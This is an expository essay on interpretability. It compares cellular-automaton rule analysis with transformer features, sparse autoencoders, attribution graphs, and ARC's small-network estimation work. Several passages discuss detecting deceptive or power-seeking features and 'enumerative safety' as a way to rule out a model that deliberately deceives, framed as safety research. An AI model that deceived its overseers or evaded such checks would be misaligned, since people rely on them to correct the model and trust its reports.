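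Marques-Pita and Rocha noticed that two rules that score higher than GKL, at about 0.845 and 0.889, also have more schemata and specify more inputs. They suggested that sensitivity to detail helps with hard cases. But the pattern comes from only a few rules, and local majority also depends on more inputs than GKL without scoring higher.

Schemata do not explain why scores fall on longer rows either. Rocha and Hordijk found that the genetic-programming rule scored 0.826 on 149 cells but 0.73 on 999, almost the same as the first particle rule at that length. The particle account at least explains such drops as the result of errors in the size contests.

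Particles can show why a particular run went wrong, for example because one region was cut off, while process symmetry explains how errors divide between starts with more 0s and starts with more 1s. If a rule has this symmetry, every start with more 0s has a partner with more 1s on which the rule does equally well or badly, so its success rates on the two kinds are equal. A reader can establish this from the table without running the rule.

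Consistent with this, GKL correctly classified 81.4 per cent of starts with more 0s and the same percentage of those with more 1s. The evolved rule that scores about 0.77 lacks GKL's symmetry, and it was right on 84.4 per cent of starts with more 0s but only 70.2 per cent of those with more 1s. The two rules have the same particle catalogue, except that left and right are swapped, so the catalogue cannot explain the difference. The lack of symmetry allows an imbalance but does not predict its size or direction.

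How closely two rules are related depends on which features are compared. GKL and the genetic-programming rule have similar schemata but very different lists of domains. GKL and the evolved rule just mentioned have the same catalogue, yet their tables differ in 31 entries even after one is reversed to match the other. Someone studying how a search might turn one rule into another would group GKL with the genetic-programming rule, while someone studying how the rules compare regions would have reason to group all three, since each can make the same comparisons. Crutchfield and colleagues also used particles to relate an evolved rule to its ancestors.

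The evidence favours schemata over particles for designing rules, because Marques-Pita and Rocha used schemata to find new rules, while Crutchfield and colleagues used particles mainly to explain what a search had already found.

Schemata are less impressive on rules that a search found with no pressure to be concise, which are the rules whose tables most need explaining. Of nine high-scoring rules that Marques-Pita and Rocha discuss, six are process-symmetric. The other three came from searches that altered the bits of the table directly. One of these, which scores 0.86, needs 21 schemata for its changes of state, while GKL needs two. GKL is readable partly because people wrote it as a short formula, and genetic programming also works with formulas.

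### From tables to domains and networks

Pita (2026), in *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata*, went further and tried to derive domains from the rule table. The paper covers elementary rules, in which the states of two adjacent cells are inputs to both cells. Pita examines which pairs of schemata can apply side by side, and whether both depend on the same shared input. If neither shared input matters to both cells, the pair is "decoupled".

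Rule 18 has five schemata: 0#0, 1#1 and #1# give 0, while 001 and 100 give 1. Pita builds a small machine that reads schemata from left to right and tracks their overlapping requirements. For rule 18, this machine has a loop in which inputs that matter alternate with inputs that do not. Replacing the inputs that matter with the schemata's output, 0, gives the rule's known domain, in which every other cell is 0.

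The answer is correct, but the replacement step needs more justification than it seems to. The loop describes a row of 1s alternating with free cells, and rule 18 turns such a row into all 0s in one step. The schema 0#0 leads more directly to the domain, because any cell between two 0s becomes 0.

Pita finds no such loop for rule 30, which also looks random and has no known domain. Across all 88 distinct types of elementary rule, the number of four-cell patterns that force decoupling correlates strongly with how often decoupling occurs in runs (rank correlation 0.89). Much of this correlation is expected, because there are only 16 four-cell patterns, and if all were equally common in a run, the share of decoupled pairs would follow exactly from the count. But four rules that permit decoupling in at least two patterns never showed it in the recorded steps. The method does not predict whether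 a rule's behaviour will be orderly, chaotic or complex, and Pita has not yet extended it to wider neighbourhoods such as those the majority-task rules use.

Rocha's group also applied schemata to networks whose parts follow different rules. In *Canalization and control in automata networks*, Marques-Pita and Rocha (2013) studied a model of the genes that divide a fruit-fly embryo into segments. The model has about 7 × 10^16 possible configurations, too many to examine one by one. With schemata, they could work out later states when they knew only part of the starting configuration, and find small sets of conditions sufficient to produce the normal pattern. They also found that more starting configurations lead to that pattern than earlier researchers had estimated.

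The same paper defines effective connectivity as the average number of inputs needed to settle a cell's next state. For GKL, a 0 that stays 0 requires two inputs, its own state and a 0 in one of the two relevant cells. A 0 that becomes 1 requires three. The same counts apply to 1s. A quarter of the table's entries change the cell's state, so the average is 2.25 of the seven inputs. The genetic-programming rule has the same average, while local majority needs four.

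*Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks* (2021) uses this measure to predict whether a network lies near the transition between order and chaos. This links local rules to global behaviour, but it only predicts the general type of behaviour, not how the network performs a task. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) describes several competing measures of such redundancy and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on which best captures biological robustness.

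Redundancy is also only one kind of structure that a table can have. *CANA* (2018), which describes software for this kind of analysis, points out that wildcards remove nothing from a parity rule, whose output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Rule 90 is a parity rule on a cell's two neighbours, so wildcards can eliminate only the middle cell, yet simple arithmetic predicts its behaviour far into the future. Schemata are therefore another vocabulary for describing rules, and a reader has to find out whether it suits the rule being studied.

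In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) credit the Game of Life with "native mechanistic interpretability", because people can build memory, signals and logic gates from its patterns and see them on the grid. This is true of machines that someone has designed. But people recognise the arrangement of moving patterns in these machines, not the birth and survival rule, so the example supports higher-level description at least as much as reading the local rule. It is also weak evidence about evolved rules, whose patterns nobody planned.

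Cohen and Gilmore added a fixed rule of this type to the layers of several neural networks. The networks' internal activity became smoother and more spatially organised, and they performed better on noisy images. But Cohen and Gilmore did not find large-scale laws that describe a network without tracking its individual units. They also chose their rule partly by eye. It was close to another rule on their summary measures, and only pictures of the activity showed that the other rule filled most of the image with activity while theirs preserved the shape of the digit.

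## Neurons, features and circuits as components of a trained network

A cellular automaton's rule is already divided into table entries, and researchers added schemata, domains and particles when the entries proved hard to interpret. Those studying trained networks have tried a longer series of units, moving from parts specified in the network's design, such as neurons, towards parts they have to search for, such as features and circuits.

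Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Two kinds of layer alternate, each adding to the numbers in these lists. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neuron layers work on each token separately. Finally, the network scores every token that could come next. It uses the same weights at every position in the text, much as an automaton uses one table for every cell. But each layer has its own weights, whereas an automaton repeats the same rule at every step.

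### Weights, neurons and attention heads

A single weight is one factor in one sum and means little without the rest of the sum. The neuron was a more promising unit to study because a researcher can collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to image networks whose early layers detect edges, and to language networks in which single neurons track quotation marks, brackets or line length.

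Researchers then grouped neurons into circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal part of the network's connection graph that performs a given task. In an image network, for example, neurons that detect curves feed into others that detect more complex shapes.

In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, which neurons cannot do because they work on one token at a time. For each token, a head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and copies information from them in those proportions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe one set of weights that determines where a head reads from and another that determines what it copies.

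Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". An attention head in an early layer has already stored with "Sally" the fact that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer uses this information to find "Sally" and copy it, so the network predicts "Sally" as the next word. The later head is called an induction head, and the two heads together form a circuit.

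Neither whole components nor single neurons have worked well as units for explaining language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note that heads and layers play many unrelated roles on different texts. Similarly, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

### Five features in two numbers

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was usually absent, it could store more by letting them overlap.

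The arithmetic is simplest if the five features are arrows of length 1, spaced evenly round a circle. Each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the store:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.951 |

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the stored pair by that feature's row, adds the two products, subtracts a constant (0.309 here) and replaces any negative result with 0.

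1. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the store holds (1, 0). The sums are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, and the final output is 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0. Feature 1 comes back somewhat weak, which larger weights could correct, and the other four stay off.
2. If features 1 and 2 are both on, the output is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is exactly right.
3. If features 1 and 3 are both on, the store holds (0.191, 0.588), and the output is 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0. The network reports feature 2, which was never on, and misses the two that were.

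This kind of error does little harm if features are rarely active. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an active feature coincides with at least one other only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent if each is active half the time.

Neither stored number stands for a single feature, since the first helps represent all five and the second helps represent four. The network's behaviour doesn't even determine the individual weights. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes the weights in the table but leaves every output the same. In a cellular automaton, by contrast, changing any bit of the rule table changes the output for some neighbourhood.

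Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. The exact method uses two neurons per feature, but when the features were rare enough, the networks found useful approximations in which each neuron helped compute several features. So superposition can affect computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks, but the result gave researchers a reason to look for directions in the activations instead of single neurons.

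### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them 0, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero values. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many features at once. A researcher then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and labels the feature.

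The penalty on active features matters because the activations alone can be ambiguous. In the example above, features 1 and 3 together produce the activations (0.191, 0.588), which are 0.618 times the row for feature 2. The same two numbers could therefore represent two strong features or one weak one. A sparse autoencoder trained on such pairs would tend to activate feature 2 alone, which will usually be correct if features are rare enough.

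*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, among others. These features were active on text about those subjects, and they also influenced the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. This influence is better evidence than correlation alone, because a feature could match a topic without affecting the output.

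"Feature" can mean either a direction in the activations or what that direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the direction and "content" for what it represents. A researcher can identify the vehicle correctly but misinterpret its content. For example, Ameisen and colleagues studied a feature that is active on sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. From examples of text, they first took it to represent sums ending in 5.

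The list of features also depends on how researchers produce it. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Sometimes a narrow feature takes over part of a broad one, so that the broad feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that individual features can differ between training runs, even when the larger spaces they occupy stay much the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. That standard seems reasonable for explanation, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features.

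### Features that persist across layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how a neuron layer turns its input into its output. Autoencoders trained at different layers can also list the same feature again at every layer that carries it.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to address both problems. Each of its features reads the token's list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. The estimated output of layer ℓ is a sum over the layers up to that point:

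estimated output of layer ℓ = Σ (k ≤ ℓ) D(k→ℓ) × a(k)

Here a(k) lists the feature values at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) is the table of learned weights by which those features contribute to layer ℓ. Training again penalises both errors and the number of active features. Researchers can then swap the neuron layers for the transcoder, which gives a "replacement model" built from features.

The saving is easy to see when the network completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...". With separate features for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. But it also hid an interaction visible in the layer-by-layer version, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If the original network does this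 too, the simpler description leaves out part of how it works.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and finally the output, while a model processed one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each link by multiplying the earlier feature's activity by the strength of its connection to the later one. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so each link's share can be calculated exactly. This only works because the method fixes the attention shares at the values they had on that prompt. The method also adds a correction wherever the transcoder failed to reproduce the original activations. A complete graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential ones.

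On the prompt "36 + 59 =", one group of features responds to the final digits 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features promote answers of about the right size, and together they favour 95. Ameisen and colleagues could check this unusually well because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active.

A single map of the connections between features that held for every prompt would be more useful than a separate map for each prompt, but superposition makes it difficult to produce. In the five-feature example, the stored pair connects each feature to itself and to the four others, for a total of 25 connections. Only five of these recover a feature. The other 20 are interference, and most of the time the subtraction and the cut-off at 0 cancel their effects. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which connections are interference.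 According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), avoiding this problem was the main reason for studying single prompts.

Fixing the attention shares also limits what the graph can show. In the "Aunt Sally" case, it shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token, which is the whole of the induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods explained this case better. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

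### Splitting up the weights

All the features above describe activations, or a substitute trained to imitate them. A substitute that matches the activations perfectly on ordinary text could still compute them differently and go wrong on unusual text. Parameter decomposition, a more recent approach, writes the network's own weights as a sum of simpler pieces. A few of these pieces should be enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.

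The five-feature network divides naturally into the five rows of the table. When only feature 1 is on, removing the other four rows leaves the output unchanged at 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0, so only feature 1's row matters for that input. When features 1 and 3 are both on, removing feature 2's row changes the output, because the false output for feature 2 disappears. A decomposition meant to reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, therefore has to count feature 2's row as active too.

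The approach is less established than sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues' long survey has sections on features, circuits and networks trained to have few weights, but none on this approach.

### Table entries or particles?

A rule-table entry is there whatever the starting configuration, whereas a particle is a pattern across several cells that occurs only in some runs. The units of a network fall between these two in different places:

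| Unit | Fixed, or dependent on the input? | Closest counterpart in a cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Fixed | Part of a table entry |
| Neuron | Fixed place and weights, variable activation | A cell and its rule |
| Attention head | Fixed weights, variable attention shares | A group of table entries |
| Feature | Fixed direction, active on few inputs | A particle |
| Cross-layer feature | The same, with effects in many layers | A particle that lasts many steps |
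| Attribution graph | Made for one prompt | A record of the particles and collisions in one run |
| Piece of the weights | Fixed, but needed on few inputs | A schema |

In several ways, features resemble the particles in a cellular automaton more closely than they resemble atoms. A feature can be spread over many neurons, which also take part in other features. It can appear at any position in a text, because the network uses the same weights everywhere. Finding it requires a separately built filter, as finding particles does. Critics of interpretability sometimes treat features as the smallest parts of a network. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 blog post, compares them to atoms, which individually reveal little about how dangerous the whole is.

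Features can be compared to the particles in a cellular automaton, even though they form a fixed list, like a rule table. The catalogue of particles is also fixed, and the starting row determines only which particles appear and where. Similarly, a feature's direction stays fixed while its activity depends on the text. Some links between features even resemble entries in a table of collisions, such as "final digits 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5".

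The likeness is weaker in how researchers establish the list. A program can test exactly whether an automaton's rule preserves a proposed domain. Sparse autoencoders offer no such test, and the number of features depends on the size the researcher chooses. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that promotes the word "during" by trying twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, but no single feature was active on all twelve.

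There is also no complete list yet of how features interact. The catalogue for the first particle rule covers the split and the two-particle collisions in six lines, and these six entries hold in every run. Researchers have mostly had to work out feature interactions one prompt at a time. Arithmetic is an exception, but even there a small 18-layer model had 2,931 prominent features for sums of two-digit numbers.

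Features also have an advantage over wide particles in an automaton, because a feature can directly affect a single later component. A neuron adds up weighted inputs from many others, so it can respond to a direction spread across a whole layer. A cell only looks up its own neighbourhood, so no cell responds to a particle as such.

### What researchers claimed

The broadest claim is that researchers can take a network apart completely. In 2020 Chris Olah, a founder of the field, and his colleagues wrote that, with enough effort, "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits". Olah (2021), in *Interpretability*, called for research that would let people "reverse engineer" trained networks into understandable algorithms, so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the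 field's aim as "to completely specify a neural network's computation".

A second claim, about safety, depends on the list of features being complete. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought that listing every feature would help, because it would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A researcher could then make statements about all of a network's features, not just the ones someone had examined.

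They suggested checking that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, rather than checking that no such feature exists. In a note, they wrote that they expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model needs some representation of lying to summarise a crime novel, for example. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, repeated the hope that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over", and called it "a vague, highly speculative idea".

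The idea became known as enumerative safety, and some later versions are stronger than the original. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes it as showing that a model is safe because all its features are safe, or unsafe because at least one is harmful or has unknown behaviour. A model that could recognise a lie might fail that test. The version in Elhage and colleagues' note avoids this problem, but it needs a complete list of the relevant circuits as well as the features, and researchers have found circuits harder to list.

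In a LessWrong discussion on Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's page, a supporter of safety arguments based on features accepted that single features might not indicate bad intent clearly enough. They suggested a rule that combines features instead. A warning might require a feature for carrying out a harmful plan to be active while features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are inactive.

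### How much the features cover

The most useful figures come from Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoders, published in March 2025:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The reconstruction error is the part of the neuron layers' output that the features fail to reproduce. It excludes attention, which these features were not trained to explain, so the unexplained share of the whole computation is larger than these figures. The error also varies between prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the graph's nodes for the garbled text represented errors. Such gaps matter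 more for safety work than the average error does, because people trying to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

Small errors also build up from layer to layer. When the transcoder replaced every neuron layer in the 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident. The particle model's close match with the final majority-task rule is not directly comparable, since it concerned an average score rather than individual outputs.

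Attribution graphs avoid this build-up by adding the errors back for each prompt, though the added parts remain unexplained. According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the graphs give insight that their readers judge satisfying for about 25 per cent of prompts. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their published accounts as simplified versions of what the graphs contain.

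### Where the researchers stood in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team wrote that the approximation error of methods such as sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". It had also expected detectors built from the features these methods find to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly had not. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still considered them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. It did not say that others should stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

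Neel Nanda, who leads that team, had himself once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. By July 2025, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, he hoped to identify 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and to fill the gaps with other techniques. That would be valuable for monitoring, but it would not support a claim about all of a model's features.

Anthropic, where much of the work on features took place, kept more of the original ambition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that without understanding models' internal mechanisms, people cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Olah and colleagues still wanted to move from circuits for single prompts to circuits that hold across all prompts, and regarded interference as a central obstacle. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions that the existence of features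 for deception or power-seeking should not alone change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. It recommends studying when these features are active and which circuits they belong to.

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) used a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether changing it would alter the model's behaviour. In July 2026, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Barez and colleagues wrote in the same year that it was still unclear whether current methods could deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

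## Small networks with every weight visible

A large language model has more weights than anyone could read, so size might be the only reason researchers have failed to explain one completely. They can check this with networks of a few hundred weights, which are about as big as the 128-entry rule table. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the central difficulty in building a theory of neural networks as "not opacity, but complexity", and this complexity appears even in surprisingly small networks.

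### The AlgZoo models

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether an AI system is safe without relying on test runs, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the models described here, all the parameters are weights. The largest model the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest they studied closely has 432, and they could not fully explain it.

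Both models learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each network reads the numbers one at a time. At each step, every neuron adds up the neurons' previous values and the new number, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative total with 0. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the neurons' values into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The same weights apply at every step, as in a cellular automaton, but every neuron can take input from all the others.

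The Alignment Research Center treats explaining such a network as estimating its accuracy from its weights. The usual way to measure accuracy is to run the network on random sequences. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 sequences typically give a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth, and halving that error takes four times as many. A good explanation must produce an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computing, without running the network on any sequences. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, the test averages the error over many versions of the network with random changes to their weights.

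Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the principle behind such "mechanistic" estimates, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies inside the network, so a correlation between two neurons can be used only if it follows from the weights. The particle models of the majority-task rules would not qualify as mechanistic, however accurate their predictions, because their builders took statistics from 10,000 runs of the real rule.

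### Ten weights

The smallest model for finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence has two neurons and ten weights. Its sequences contain only two numbers, so the right answer is the position of the smaller one. It makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 sequences.

The Alignment Research Center also hand-built a version that is never wrong and is easier to follow. Here, x and y are the two numbers.

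1. The network reads x. The first neuron takes the value x and the second takes −x. Whichever is negative becomes 0.
2. The network reads y. The first neuron's new total is the second neuron's old value, minus its own, plus y, which always comes to y − x. The second neuron's total is the reverse, x − y. Again, a negative total becomes 0.
3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or y − x. The score for the second position is x − y.

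If x is 3 and y is 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step. The next totals are −2 and 2, so the neurons hold 0 and 2. The scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained network has the same arrangement of plus and minus signs, but its weights are less exact. The second score minus the first is a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but unequal. Their values depend on which neurons are at 0, so they differ across six wedge-shaped regions of the (x, y) plane. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, which contain the line x = y where the correct answer changes, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048.

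This small difference tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from x = y, leaving two thin wedges where the network gives the wrong answer. The test sequences are equally likely to fall in any direction from the centre of the graph, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely from random trials would have taken tens of thousands of sequences.

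A stricter measure, called surprise accounting, counts how much an explanation leaves to coincidence in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing a particular way. Here the researchers checked the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), compared a₀ with a₁ in four regions (4 bits) and found them nearly equal in the other two (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. They consider a network fully understood if this total, plus any surprise still left in the result, is no larger than the number of bits training used to select the weights. They thought 40 bits was plausibly about right.

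This analysis examined the regions one at a time. The Alignment Research Center would not accept this approach for a network that takes many more steps, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights.

### From 32 weights to 432

The 32-weight model has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, it has too many regions for a list of them all to be a satisfactory explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates roughly matched sampling for the same amount of computation. They were less sure that they fully understood this model, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

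The 432-weight model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and scores 95.3 per cent. Here the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job, and two of them, numbered 2 and 4, turned out to keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' old values. Neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or 0 if the result is negative. For the sequence 2, 5, 3, they behave like this:

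| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on these two. One compares the latest number with the largest so far. The others do the same but leave out one recent number. This is useful because the maximum drops only if the omitted number was the largest. The researchers extended the idea to a hand-built 22-neuron network, which scores 99 per cent.

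The researchers did not explain the other 11 neurons, most of which have many strong connections, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of their own design. The five descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. The Alignment Research Center said that matching sampling on this model and most of the larger ones would be a major breakthrough, and challenged other researchers to do it.

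Readers soon made progress on parts of the model. One found that the signals reaching four of the neurons closely followed a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Another reader, Keane, found that the model became 100 per cent accurate when all but the two largest numbers were set to 0. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Disabling almost any neuron reduced accuracy, so few could be ignored.

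Keane also showed that, given which neurons are above 0 at each step, the whole run reduces to linear arithmetic. But the formula for the four neurons came from observed activity, and the linear calculation requires knowing which neurons are active, so neither produces the accuracy from the weights alone. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a lecture at the end of August 2026, Hilton (2026) still presented the AlgZoo networks as uninterpreted and described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult.

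### Starting from random weights

The centre's researchers have turned to networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to discover. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and following a network through training is the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder.

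Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the spread of possible activations at each layer using each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together, and corrections involving larger groups. Their method calculates how the weights change these statistics from one layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network. On networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked groups of four neurons did worse than sampling.

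The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Using as much computation as 5,695 random trials, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Events that rare would usually not occur even once in that many trials.

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve on these results. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers acknowledged that good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". The first prize round used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, the most accurate entries generally ran the network on carefully chosen inputs instead of relying on formulas alone. Two teams independently found that multiplying the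 formulas' answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, but nobody could derive that number. In nearly all the final write-ups, contestants disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments. The second round, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used wider, shallower networks and closed on 17 October.

An AI system also settled a question about the test itself. The centre's researchers believe that for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic estimate of the average output does at least as well as sampling, which they call the matching sampling principle. They had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always do slightly better than sampling, but *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The researchers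 checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, but it removes a possible way to replace the current informal definition of "mechanistic" with a formal one. If the conjecture had been true, researchers would have had an exact property to search for.

Even a method that passed the test might not help a person understand a network. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) expect that a complete explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. They want an algorithm to read the explanation and understand the network fully, whereas most interpretability research aims to give people a partial understanding.

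### Addition on a clock face

The best-known success in completely understanding a trained network involves modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 8 is at an angle of 240° and 7 is at 210°. Adding the angles gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 8 + 7 is indeed 3 on a clock. But the network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them using these identities:

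cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 7, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and the sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then scores each possible answer, at angle C, by calculating cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum of 1 when C is the correct angle.

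With 113 positions on the circle, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, too close to the correct answer's 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers, and adds up the scores. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle. Nanda and colleagues found five such circles. Removing them from the network's output destroyed its performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

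In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found that similar networks sometimes use a different method, which starts from the average of the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The midpoint between 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 7.5, or 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450° again. The method works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is poorly defined. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both.

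The original account also did not explain how the neurons carried out the required multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked this out for networks that use the averaging method in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximate area under a curve, and the total area gives the trigonometric quantity the network needs.

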